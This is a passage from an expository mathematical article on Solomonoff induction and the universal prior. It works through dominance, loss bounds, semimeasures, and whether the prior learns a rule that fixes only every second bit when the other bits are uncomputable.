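# Solomonoff induction on simple but uncomputable bit sequences

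## How the Solomonoff prior turns programs into predictions

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the bits before it. It considers every computer program that could have produced those bits and combines their predictions for the next bit, giving shorter programs more weight. No program can carry out this method exactly. The best-known result about it is that it eventually learns to predict any sequence that a program can output.

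The method goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which described four models for extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. One of them set a sequence's prior probability by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) output it. The paper offered mostly heuristic arguments and few proofs. Leonid Levin made the construction rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff's *Complexity-Based Induction Systems* (1978) proved the main theorem, that the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

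That condition leaves out a good deal that is easy to describe. Here are three sequences, with positions counted from 1:

- the alternating sequence, 01 repeated for ever;
- a sequence with 0 at every even position and arbitrary bits at the odd positions;
- the halting indicator, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program in some fixed list eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever.

One sentence is enough to describe each sequence, but only the alternating sequence is certain to be the output of a program. Whether a program outputs the sequence with the fixed zeros depends on what fills the odd positions. If coin tosses fill them, almost certainly no program does, because all programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many infinite bit sequences to number this way. No program outputs the halting indicator, as explained below.

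Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to predict well when the source of the bits is uncomputable. They add that this matters because people can reasonably hope to predict some of these sequences, at least in part. For example, a person who sees a zero at every even position will soon expect the next one. Whether the Solomonoff prior predicts these zeros as well depends on exactly how it turns programs into probabilities.

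### Coin flips into a universal machine

A monotone machine reads input bits and writes output bits from left to right, and it never erases a bit it has written. It can keep writing forever after reading only a few input bits, so a short program can produce an infinite sequence.

A program can list all the monotone machines, and the universal monotone machine U uses such a list. U's input starts with a code for some number i, and U behaves exactly as the ith machine would on the rest of the input. The code has to mark its own end so that U can tell where the ith machine's input starts. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one such code, in which a run of ones gives the length of a number, that number gives the length of the machine's description, and the description follows.

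Now let fair coin flips supply the input. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x. Any particular program p, if it is ℓ(p) bits long, turns up at the start of the coin flips with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal for x if U's output on it begins with x and no longer does once the last bit of the program is gone. Without that condition the sum would count the same program again and again with useless bits stuck on the end. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives the definition in this form.

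Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, arrive at the same sum from a different starting point. They assume only that some program of at most ℓ bits governs the world, and they treat all strings of ℓ bits as equally likely. A program ten bits shorter than the limit leaves ten bits free, which can be filled in 1,024 ways, so it accounts for 1,024 times as many strings as a program that needs the full length. Shorter programs therefore get more weight even though the assumption did not favor them, and Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is not persuaded, because the same class of priors can be obtained from input bits that follow quite different distributions, where program length no longer has this clear meaning. He also holds that the proofs rely on a different property,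 dominance. He is right about the proofs, as shown below, though the formula with program lengths remains the easiest one to calculate with.

To predict, one divides. The probability that bit b comes next after x is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

The probability that b follows x is the weight on programs whose output begins with x and continues with b, divided by the weight on all programs whose output begins with x. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, because a program that writes a wrong bit is permanently excluded and the remaining programs keep their weights relative to each other.

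A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the machine writes something on only four inputs (a real universal machine has infinitely many), and in each case only after reading the whole program:

- A, 3 bits long, writes 010101… for ever; its weight is 8/64.
- B, 4 bits long, writes zeros for ever; its weight is 4/64.
- C, 5 bits long, writes 010 and then computes on for ever without writing anything more; its weight is 2/64.
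- D, 6 bits long, writes 01 and then zeros for ever; its weight is 1/64.

Suppose the true sequence is the alternating one. All four programs output 0 first, so M(0) is 15/64. The predictions after that are as follows.

| Bits so far | M of those bits | Probability of 0 next | Probability of 1 next | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/64 | 4/15 | 11/15 | 1 |
| 01 | 11/64 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 11/64 | 1/11 | 8/11 | 9/11 |
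| 0101 | 8/64 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second bit, 1, rules out B. The third bit, 0, rules out nothing, because A, C and D all predict it. The fourth bit, 1, rules out C and D, leaving only A, whose predictions are correct from then on.

The prefix complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program (one that itself shows where it ends) that outputs x and then halts. M(x) is never smaller than 2^(−K(x)) by more than a constant factor, but it can be much larger. Rathmanner and Hutter say the two are roughly equal because the shortest program contributes the most, but they diverge when x is a string of n zeros and n grows. The program that writes zeros forever contributes to M(x) for every n, so M(x) stays above a fixed positive value. A program that outputs n zeros and halts must encode n, so K(x) grows without limit. Lattimore and colleagues cite a result that the gap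 between M(x) and 2^(−K(x)) widens along every infinite sequence, not only along simple ones.

### Why the probabilities add up to less than one

In the toy case, the probabilities that the next bit after 010 is 0 or 1 sum to 9/11. The remaining 2/11 belongs to program C, which writes 010 and then nothing more. Because of programs like C, M is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, meaning that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). For the real M, the sum is always less, because for every string x some program writes x and then nothing more.

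No program can filter out exactly these programs in advance, because in general it cannot tell whether a program has stopped writing for good or is taking a long time over its next bit. Sterkenburg presents this as a drawback one must accept to get universality. No program can list all and only the computable probability measures, and a mixture of all of them is uncomputable. But a program can list the wider class that includes machines that stop writing, and this class contains a member, M, that covers all the others.

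Lattimore and colleagues describe the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg reasonably objects to this kind of interpretation because, if the sequence might really end, one could encode the ending in the bits like anything else. He treats the semimeasure as a formal necessity, not a belief about the world.

Solomonoff's own repair was to rescale. The normalised prior M_norm gives the empty string the value 1, and at each step it divides M's two values by their sum:

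M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the toy case, the probabilities after 010 become 8/9 for a 1 and 1/9 for a 0. Other ways of normalising exist, but Solomonoff defends this one on the grounds that it makes the ratio of M_norm(x) to M(x) as large as possible for every x. The ratio is never below 1, because each step divides by a number no greater than M(x). Most researchers have worked with plain M, which is technically more convenient. For most theorems the choice makes no difference, but Lattimore and colleagues found that it matters for rules that fix only some of the bits.

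### Three grades of computability

No program can decide which programs halt. All the programs that take a whole number as input can be numbered. If some program H could determine, for every n, whether program n halts on input n, then we could write a program G that runs H first. If program n halts on input n, G runs it and outputs the result plus one. Otherwise, G outputs 0. G always halts, and since it is a program that takes a whole number as input, it has a number in the list, say k. On input k, G would then have to output one more than its own output on input k, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

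The halting indicator is also uncomputable. "Program n run on input n" is itself a program that needs no further input, so it appears in the fixed list of programs used to define the indicator. If a program could output the indicator, we could look up the bit at that position and decide what H was supposed to decide. Sterkenburg uses the same diagonal argument to show that no program can list exactly those computable functions that give an answer on every input.

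Failing to be computable comes in degrees, and the differences matter for nearly everything about M. A sequence is computable if one program outputs its bits in order. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with a series of values that never go down, though nobody can tell how close the latest value is. A quantity is limit computable if a program can make successive guesses that settle on it in the end. Those guesses may go up or down, and no signal marks the point where they have settled. (For a single bit, settling means that the program changes its guess only finitely often.)

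The halting indicator is uncomputable but limit computable. An algorithm can start by guessing 0 for every program, run all the programs in parallel, and change a guess to 1 when that program halts. Each guess changes at most once, but a 0 that has stood for a billion steps could still change on the next one.

M is lower semicomputable by much the same procedure. The procedure runs all possible inputs in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn, and adds the weight of each new minimal program found to write x to a running total. This total only rises, and it approaches M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as the totals rise. M's predictions are limit computable but, as Sterkenburg shows, not lower semicomputable. The same is true of the values of M_norm.

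### Dominance

M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of what any lower semicomputable semimeasure gives it. In symbols, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is a constant c > 0 such that

M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x.

The constant depends on ν but not on x. This property is called dominance. The proof uses the fact that every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises from some monotone machine fed with coin flips. Suppose the machine for ν is number i in U's list, and the code for i is 20 bits long. With probability 2^(−20), the first 20 coin flips match that code, and from then on U does exactly what the ith machine does. So M(x) is at least 2^(−20) times ν(x) for every x. With an efficient code, the constant is about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν.

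Even a factor of a millionth gives a good guarantee, because it applies once to the whole string rather than at every bit. Over a million bits, it makes almost no difference per bit.

Solomonoff says that the 1978 convergence theorem depends on this constant. The theorem applies to bits drawn from a computable probability measure μ. If the difference between μ's probability for a 1 and the normalised prior's is squared at each position, the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence stays below roughly K(μ) · ln 2 / 2. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 35, however long the sequence is. Peter Gács later proved a version for plain M, with a larger constant.

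Dominance also limits how much the choice of universal machine matters. Each machine's prior dominates every other's, so two such priors differ by at most a constant factor on all strings, and K changes by at most an additive constant. Sterkenburg warns against reading too much into this, because a contrived choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large for any one string, and for each pair of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge.

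### Counting errors through cumulative loss

The convergence theorem concerns averages over a random source. For a single definite sequence, such as the halting indicator, we need a measure of error that doesn't involve a source. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its loss on that bit is −log₂ p. This is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and two bits if p was 1/4. The cumulative loss is the sum of the losses on all the bits so far.

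The losses of M add up neatly. The probability of the first bit is M(x₁), that of the second is M(x₁x₂)/M(x₁), that of the third is M(x₁x₂x₃)/M(x₁x₂), and so on. In the product every term except the last cancels, which leaves M of the whole string. Taking logarithms gives the chain rule:

cumulative loss on x₁…xₙ = −log₂ M(x₁…xₙ).

In the toy case, the four losses on the string 0101 are about 2.09, 0.45, 0 and 0.46 bits. They sum to 3 bits, which is −log₂(8/64) and also the length of program A. M_norm gives every string at least as much probability as M does, so its cumulative loss is never higher. On 0101 it is about 0.62 bits.

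If we always guess the bit to which M gives the higher probability, the number of wrong guesses on x is at most the cumulative loss, −log₂ M(x). When a guess is wrong, the actual bit's probability was no higher than that of the guessed bit. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the actual bit had probability at most 1/2 and adds at least one bit to the loss.

A limit on the number of wrong guesses does not limit the total loss. A predictor that gives probability 0.6 to the correct bit every time never guesses wrong, yet it loses about 0.74 bits at each step, so its total loss grows without limit. Under plain M, the right guess can even have a probability below one half. For the first bit of the toy case, 0 had probability 15/64, 1 had probability 0, and the rest of the probability belonged to inputs that produce no output. If the total loss on an infinite sequence is finite, the loss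 at each bit must tend to zero and the probability of the correct bit must tend to one, which is a stronger conclusion than a limit on the number of wrong guesses.

Put dominance and the chain rule together and the result is

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/c).

For any lower semicomputable competitor, M's loss on every string exceeds the competitor's by at most a constant. For example, let ν be the measure of a coin that lands on 1 three times out of four. On a string of 100 bits with 75 ones, ν's loss is about 81 bits. If the code for ν's machine takes 15 bits, M's loss on that string is at most about 96 bits, even if the string did not come from such a coin. If ν instead puts all its probability on one computable sequence, its loss along that sequence is zero, so M's total loss, and therefore its number of wrong guesses, stays below a constant however long the sequence runs.

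The inequality holds for any string, from any source. So if some lower semicomputable semimeasure gives high probability to a sequence's prefixes, M must do nearly as well, even if no program outputs the sequence. But the inequality limits only the total loss, not the loss at chosen positions. This matters for a sequence whose odd bits are arbitrary, because only the even bits could be predictable.

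## Repeating patterns and stored lists of bits

The alternating sequence 010101… is the easiest example of the dominance guarantee. If the shortest program for it is 20 bits long, M's cumulative loss on it never exceeds 20 bits, and always guessing the bit with the higher probability under M is wrong at most 20 times. The total probability that M assigns to wrong bits has a similar limit.

### Adding up the errors

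Call one minus the probability of the correct bit the error at that bit. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two are nearly equal when p is close to 1 (at p = 0.9 they are 0.100 and 0.105) and far apart when p is small (at p = 0.1 they are 0.90 and 2.30). Applying this at every bit of x = x₁…xₙ and adding up gives

sum of errors ≤ ln(1/M(x₁)) + ln(1/M(x₂ | x₁)) + … = ln(1/M(x)) ≤ ln(2^k) = k ln 2.

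The equality again follows from the chain rule, and the last step holds because a k-bit program for the sequence makes M(x) at least 2^(−k). The right-hand side does not depend on the number of bits n, so the bound holds for the whole infinite sequence. For k = 20, the bound is about 14.

Hutter (2007) gives this proof in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the result as k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the sequence. The constant accounts for the choice of universal prior, which changes M by at most a constant factor.

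The proof does not depend on repetition, so the same guarantee holds for the binary digits of π, with their own k. For k = 20, at most 138 errors can be 0.1 or larger. The limit does not determine where the large errors occur. For example, a slightly longer program can write a million alternating bits and then zeros forever. M makes a large error at the switch, even though it had been predicting the alternating bits well.

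An older method, Laplace's rule of succession, does worse on an even simpler sequence, all ones. After n ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter reports that Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises since the creation and put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. On the all-ones sequence, the rule's errors (the probabilities it gives to a 0) are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. After a million ones, the rule gives only about an even chance that the next million bits will all be ones.

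M avoids this problem. Along a computable sequence, M(x) never rises as x gets longer and never falls below 2^(−k), so it levels off at a positive value. The probability of any further stretch of the sequence is the ratio of a later value to an earlier one, which tends to 1 even for stretches of unlimited length. Hutter attributes the difference to the starting assumptions. Laplace's rule starts with probability spread evenly over all possible frequencies of ones, which leaves none for the exact hypothesis "always 1", while M gives the program for that hypothesis a positive initial weight.

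### The doubt that remains at position n

In the toy case with four programs, only the alternating program still matched the data after four bits, so the predictions were certain. With a real universal machine, predictions never become certain, because there are always other programs that match the bits seen so far and break the pattern later.

Any program p that fits the first n − 1 bits can be changed to get bit n wrong by putting in front of it an instruction to run p until it has written n − 1 bits, then write the wrong bit and stop. This instruction takes a fixed number of bits, q, plus K(n) bits to specify n, so the combined program is q + K(n) bits longer than p. The same prefix works for every program that agrees with the bits so far, so each of them has a deviating copy with 2^(−q−K(n)) times its weight. The probability of the wrong bit at position n is therefore at least 2^(−K(n)),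 up to a constant factor.

Hutter proves this lower limit, which holds for every sequence, and also an upper limit. For each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., consider the string that follows the pattern for n − 1 bits and then breaks it. No output can begin with two of these strings, so their M-values add up to at most 1. A program that contains the pattern can approximate these values from below. Any weights on the whole numbers with these two properties are at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)), by a version of dominance that holds for K. The probability of the wrong bit is the M-value of the nth string divided by M of the first n − 1 bits. Since that divisor is at least 2^(−k), the probability is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). For a simple computable sequence, the probability of the wrong bit at position n is therefore of the order of 2^(−K(n)).

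The phrase "of the order of" leaves out a constant factor that can be very large. Hutter's upper limit contains a factor of 2^(2k), which is about a trillion for a 20-bit program. With a factor that large, the upper limit gives no information unless K(n) exceeds 40. How the doubt varies with n is therefore better established than its actual size.

K(n) does not grow steadily. A program can produce 2^20 (1,048,576) from the exponent 20, which has only five binary digits. The exponent takes 12 bits in the code described earlier, in which a run of ones gives the length of the number's length. If the instruction to raise 2 to that power takes 6 more, the total is 18. A typical 20-digit binary number has no such shortcut and takes 31 bits in the same code. If these figures were the true values of K, the doubt at 2^20 would be 2^13 (about 8,000) times as large as at a typical 20-digit neighbour.

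For most numbers, the shortest program can be only slightly shorter than this code allows. There are fewer than 2^13 programs shorter than 13 bits, so fewer than one in 128 of the numbers below 2^20 can have such a program. More generally, *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states that more than 99% of the strings of any given length have a complexity within a fixed constant of that length. The gap between powers of two and typical numbers of similar size widens for larger powers: 2^1000 takes about 25 bits in the code above, while a typical number of similar size takes about a thousand. Some numbers close to a power of two are also easy to describe, such as 2^20 + 1, where the doubt is nearly as large as at 2^20.

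Rathmanner and Hutter compare a run of 1,000,000 ones with a run of 982,093. M gives a 0 a higher probability after the round number of ones, though the probability is almost negligible in both cases. Hutter admits that it looks odd for a predictor to give doomsday a higher probability on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day. In defence of this behaviour, he mentions the software failures people expected on 1 January 2000 and the early embryo, whose cell count runs through the powers of two. He also notes that observers seldom know exactly when a sequence started, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the peaks in probability.

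These examples show that special numbers sometimes matter, but they give no reason to expect a white raven at the millionth sighting. A better defence is that the values 2^(−K(n)) for all n add up to at most 1, so there cannot be many large peaks. For most n the value is below 1/n, and it is never smaller than about 1/(n (log₂ n)²). So even for the simplest pattern the doubt shrinks slowly, only a little faster than under Laplace's rule, but fast enough that its sum stays finite.

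### Arbitrary bits before a rule

Now suppose the sequence starts with m arbitrary bits and then alternates. A program can output it by writing the m bits from a stored list and then alternating. The program's length is m bits plus an overhead for the rule and for marking where the list ends. Each stored bit halves the program's weight and adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the limit on the total error.

M's predictions stay near one half until the list ends. Suppose the first 60 bits of a 100-bit list have appeared. Of the programs that store 100 bits, 2^40 agree with these 60, one for each way of filling the remaining 40 places, and all of them are equally long. Half of them write 0 next and the other half write 1, so together these programs give 0 and 1 equal weight.

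Rathmanner and Hutter use the same fact to explain the prior weight of a hypothesis built to fit known evidence. If the hypothesis just contains the evidence, its description is at least as long as the shortest description of the evidence, so its weight is correspondingly small. The weight depends only on the hypothesis's length, not on whether it came before or after the data.

M's predictions can drift away from one half if the supposedly arbitrary bits happen to follow a pattern, but this is rare. The M-values of all m-bit strings add up to at most 1, so at most one string in 1,024 can have an M-value more than 1,024 times 2^(−m). For the rest, the cumulative loss is at least m − 10 bits. Any rule for guessing bits gets half of them wrong on average over all 2^m possible lists, so no other method does better. At a probability of one half, the error is 0.5 per bit, so the total error over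 the list is about m/2, somewhat below the limit of 0.69m.

Once the alternation begins, the length of the list hardly affects how quickly M's predictions start to follow it. The main competitor is a very short program that copies its remaining input to the output. Copying fits any data, but each bit of output uses one more coin flip, which halves the weight of copying. The program that stores the list and then alternates also uses one coin flip for each of the m stored bits, but none for the bits that follow the rule. Suppose that this program's overhead is 20 bits more than that of copying, and that no other programs matter. The weights and predictions then develop as follows.

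| Bits of the rule seen | Weight of "list, then rule" relative to copying | Probability of the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,048,576 | 0.5000005 |
| 15 | 1 : 32 | 0.515 |
| 20 | 1 : 1 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 32 : 1 | 0.985 |
| 30 | 1,024 : 1 | 0.9995 |

The m stored bits cancel because both programs contain them. The length of the list matters only because marking where it ends takes extra bits, and that number grows roughly as the logarithm of m. A list of a million bits therefore delays learning the rule by perhaps a few dozen bits compared with no list.

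Hutter makes a similar point with an image of a million arbitrary bits that repeats forever. The bound on the total error allows about a million errors, which he calls quite useless as a forecast. He therefore cites a second bound, on the expected errors after n observations, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the source given the data already seen. After the image has appeared once, the description "the same again" is enough, so the expected remaining errors stay below a small constant.

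### The price of exceptions

A stored list can also record where a rule fails. Suppose the first 1,000 bits alternate, except for flipped bits at 10 positions that follow no pattern. A program can run the rule and flip the bits at the stored positions. Naming one position among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, so listing the 10 positions one after another takes about 100 bits.

Such a list records the order of its entries, which the program does not need. The same ten positions can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so recording their order wastes about 22 bits. A better program treats the exceptions as a set. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 positions from 1,000, and a program can go through them in a fixed order, so it needs only the number of the right choice, which takes about 78 bits.

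| Exceptions among 1,000 positions | Listed singly, in bits | As a set, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 78 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 464 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 995 |

Both methods must also encode the number of exceptions and the number of positions they cover. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a formula for the set method that includes this overhead, which is about 23 bits for 10 exceptions among 1,000 positions. With a 20-bit program for the rule, the whole description takes about 120 bits, compared with 1,000 for storing the sequence itself. When half the positions are exceptions, describing the set takes about as many bits as the data, so the rule saves nothing.

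*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes the general form of such a program. The first part specifies a finite set that contains the string, and the second part gives the string's number within the set, which takes log₂ of the set's size in bits. In the example, the set contains every 1,000-bit string that departs from the alternation at exactly 10 positions. The set of all 1,000-bit strings would take few bits to specify but would leave 1,000 bits for the second part, while the set containing only the string itself would put the whole description into the first part. Among the descriptions with the shortest total length, the one with the shortest first part separates the regular features of the data from the arbitrary ones. Kolmogorov introduced a function for studying this trade-off in a talk in Tallinn in 1974.

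Predicting the exceptions takes almost the same number of bits as storing them. A predictor can mark each position with 1 if it is an exception and 0 if it is not, and apply Laplace's rule to the marks. It isn't given the number of exceptions in advance, and its cumulative loss over the 1,000 positions is about 88 bits. By dominance, M's loss exceeds this by at most the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, including the alternating rule.

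If no exceptions occur after position 1,000, the 120-bit description covers the whole infinite sequence. The total error then stays below about 84, and the predictions converge to certainty. If patternless exceptions continue at a rate of one in a hundred, no finite list covers them. The probability assigned to the rule's bit then settles near 99%, and the average log loss is about 0.08 bits per position. The same reasoning applies to the halting indicator, where the exceptions are programs that run for a long time before they halt.

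### An endless list of coin flips

If the list goes on for ever and a fair coin supplies every bit, the k ln 2 limit no longer applies, because almost certainly no single program outputs the sequence. The shortest program for the first n flips grows by about one bit per flip. But the convergence theorem of 1978 does apply, because the fair coin is a simple, computable source. If the coin takes 10 bits to describe, the expected sum of the squared differences between one half and the normalised prior's predictions is at most about 3.5 over the whole infinite sequence. The prediction therefore lies outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 at no more than about 350 positions on average.

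M's cumulative loss on the flips grows without limit, by about one bit per flip, and about half its guesses are wrong. No predictor can expect to do better, because earlier flips carry no information about later ones. The LessWrong post *Solomonoff induction on a random string* first raised the worry that the method would form a terrible hypothesis about such data. After reading the comments, its author concluded that the method gives equal weight to programs that write 0 next and programs that write 1, but never stops searching for a pattern.

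The never-ending search goes through programs that store all the flips so far and then follow some rule. One writes only zeros from then on, and another of almost the same length writes only ones, so together they hardly move the prediction from one half. If the flips stopped and only zeros followed, the program that writes zeros would come to dominate the prediction within a few dozen bits, just as the alternating rule did after its list.

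## A rule for every second bit when the other bits follow none

An infinite bit sequence can have a 0 at every even position and the result of a fair coin toss at every odd one. It might begin 10 00 10 10 00, with spaces added between the pairs. Almost certainly no program outputs such a sequence, but a program can compute the probability that it begins with any given string. A string that covers n odd positions has probability 2^(−n) if all its even bits are 0, and probability zero otherwise. The source is therefore a computable probability measure, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies.

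Dominance and the chain rule also limit the errors at the even positions directly. Suppose the source takes 20 bits to describe. M's cumulative loss over n pairs is then at most n + 20 bits. Every predictor loses at least one bit per fair coin toss on average, so the odd positions account for at least n bits of the expected loss. That leaves at most 20 bits for all the even positions together, so their expected total error is at most 20 ln 2, or about 14, however long the sequence runs. M_norm always gives the correct bit at least as much probability as M does, so the same limit holds for it.

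A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, so the probability of a 0 at the even positions almost surely tends to 1. Convergence may still fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports that M's predictions can fail to converge even on some Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective test of randomness. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences but lacks M's dominance.

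The guarantee no longer holds if the odd bits are arbitrary. They might be the bits of the halting indicator, or an opponent might choose each one after seeing M's prediction for it. Such a sequence need not have a computable source, and a result averaged over coin flips gives no guarantee for a single deliberately chosen sequence.

Hutter posed this case as an open problem in a 2005 book and again in 2009. In his version, each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the sequence is otherwise uncomputable. Hutter remarked that every child would soon spot the repetition, while nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would. According to Lattimore and colleagues, experts failed to solve the problem for six years. They also say it matters in practice because of online classification, where a learner sees an image of a handwritten character, guesses which character it is, and then sees the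 correct label. The labels follow from the images by a fairly simple rule, but there may be no computable process behind the images.

### The argument from shorter programs

Comparing program lengths suggests, but does not prove, that Solomonoff induction will learn the rule. After 100 bits with zeros at the even positions, a program that stores everything contains 100 bits of data, while one that writes the zeros by rule and stores only the odd bits contains 50. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, the second program is 30 bits shorter and has about a billion times the weight. Each further pair of bits doubles this advantage.

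The comparison is correct, but it covers only two of the infinitely many programs that fit the data. A program can put a 1 at the next even position without storing all 100 bits. It might compute the bits at odd positions from a description much shorter than 50 bits and write a 0 at every earlier even position.

We can try to counter each of these rivals with a corrected copy, made by adding a fixed instruction that runs the program but replaces whatever it writes at even positions with 0. If the instruction takes q bits, each corrected copy has 2^(−q) times the weight of the original program. The total weight on the correct bit is therefore at least 2^(−q) times the weight on the wrong one. This bound holds for every choice of odd bits, but it is very weak. With q = 20, M_norm could still give the correct bit a probability of only about one in a million forever. To show that the probability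 tends to 1, we would have to show that the share of the weight on programs that break the rule tends to 0.

For a computable sequence, the proof in the previous section got its limit by dividing the total for all the ways of breaking the pattern, which is at most 1, by M of the bits so far, which never fell below 2^(−k). Along an uncomputable sequence, M tends to zero. After 100 bits, 50 of them patternless, M is around 2^(−50), and dividing 1 by that gives about 2^50, which is too large to be a useful limit.

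### A mixture that never learns

The gap in the argument is easier to see with just two hypotheses. Suppose a predictor gives half its prior weight to each of these:

- *even zeros*: the even bits are all 0 and a fair coin decides the odd bits;
- *odd zeros*: the odd bits are all 0 and a fair coin decides the even bits.

The actual sequence is all zeros. Both hypotheses fit it however many bits are observed. The rule "every even bit is 0" is true and starts with a weight of 1/2.

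| Bits seen, all 0 | Weight of *even zeros* | Weight of *odd zeros* | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A 0 at an odd position has probability 1 under *odd zeros* and 1/2 under *even zeros*, so it shifts weight to *odd zeros*. The next 0, at an even position, shifts the same amount back. The weight of *even zeros* therefore alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, and the predictor gives each 0 at an even position a probability of only 2/3, no matter how many pairs came before.

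The predictor nonetheless has the same cumulative loss as the hypothesis *even zeros* after every pair. It loses log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits at the odd position and log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits at the even one, which add up to exactly one bit. *Even zeros* also loses exactly one bit per pair, all of it at the odd position. The predictor does better than a coin flip at the odd positions, but its errors at the even positions cancel that gain. If the odd bits were real coin flips, the predictor could not do better than a coin flip on them on average, which is why the bound of 14 held in that case.

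M predicts this sequence well, since a short program writes zeros for ever. But adding one hypothesis to M can cause the same trouble. In a new sequence, every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is the one to which M_norm gives the lower probability. The added hypothesis, H, gives each of these odd bits probability 1 and treats the even bits as coin flips. The mixture starts with equal weight on M_norm and H. On every pair, M_norm gives the odd bit at most 1/2 and the even bit at most 1, while H gives the odd bit 1 and the even bit 1/2. H therefore has at least as much weight as M_norm after each pair. Just before each even bit it has at least 2/3 of the weight, so the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at most 2/3.

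H is uncomputable, since computing its odd bits would require M_norm's exact predictions. M does not contain H, so the example doesn't refute M. But it does rule out any proof that relies only on the rule having positive weight and never being wrong, because both remain true when H is added to the mixture. A successful proof has to use the fact that M's programs are computable.

### Why the chain rule does not settle it

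Computability matters here because dominance depends on it. Consider a competitor ν that copies M_norm's predictions at the odd positions and predicts 0 with probability 1 at every even position. On a sequence with zeros at the even positions, ν's total loss equals M_norm's loss on the odd bits. If dominance applied to ν, M_norm's total loss would exceed this by at most a constant. M_norm's loss on all the even bits together would then be at most that constant, so it would learn the rule as quickly as it learns a computable sequence.

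Dominance covers only lower semicomputable semimeasures, though, and ν need not be one. M's predictions are not lower semicomputable, so its predictions of the odd bits alone may not be either.

Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, considers pairs of predictors in which one predicts only the odd bits and the other only the even bits, each seeing all earlier bits. Any computable semimeasure splits exactly into a computable pair. But for any lower semicomputable pair, there is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and a sequence on which the pair's combined probability falls behind the semimeasure's by a further factor of at least 4/3 every two bits. At that rate, the pair's total log loss is about 21 bits higher after 100 bits of the sequence.

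Bauwens connects this with a paradox about gambling that Andrej Muchnik discovered. There is a sequence on which a gambler who may bet on every bit can win unlimited amounts, but a gambler who may bet only on the odd bits, or only on the even bits, cannot. The paradox holds for lower semicomputable betting strategies but disappears when the strategies must be computable.

Bauwens's sequences do not have zeros at their even positions, so they don't settle this case. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in 2026 that for this pattern too, no constant limits the total error at the even positions, so the argument could not have worked with any choice of competitor. If M_norm learns the rule, it does so only in a weaker sense than it learns a computable sequence.

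### Turning rule-breakers into programs that halt

M_norm does learn the pattern in every second bit. Lattimore and colleagues proved this in 2011 for every partial pattern that a total computable rule describes. Such a rule is a program that halts on every finite string with one of three answers: the next bit is 0, the next bit is 1, or no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are right, then M_norm's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where the rule makes a prediction, whatever the other bits are. Two examples of such rules are "0 at every even position" and "repeat the last bit at every even position".

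The proof concerns programs that break the rule. Suppose the rule requires zeros at the even positions and a program writes 100011001…, which first breaks the rule at position 6. A new machine can run the program, check each bit as it appears, and halt at the first violation with the output 100011. On this machine, a program that could have gone on writing forever outputs a finite string and halts. It needs no extra bits to specify where the string ends, because the violation marks the end.

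The weights of these programs must not count the same coin flips twice. If a program breaks the rule after reading 12 input bits, every longer program that starts with those 12 bits has the same output up to the violation. The machine keeps only the shorter program, replacing any longer ones it found first. Replacement can only increase the total weight for an output. No remaining program is the beginning of another, so their weights add up to at most 1 over all the different outputs.

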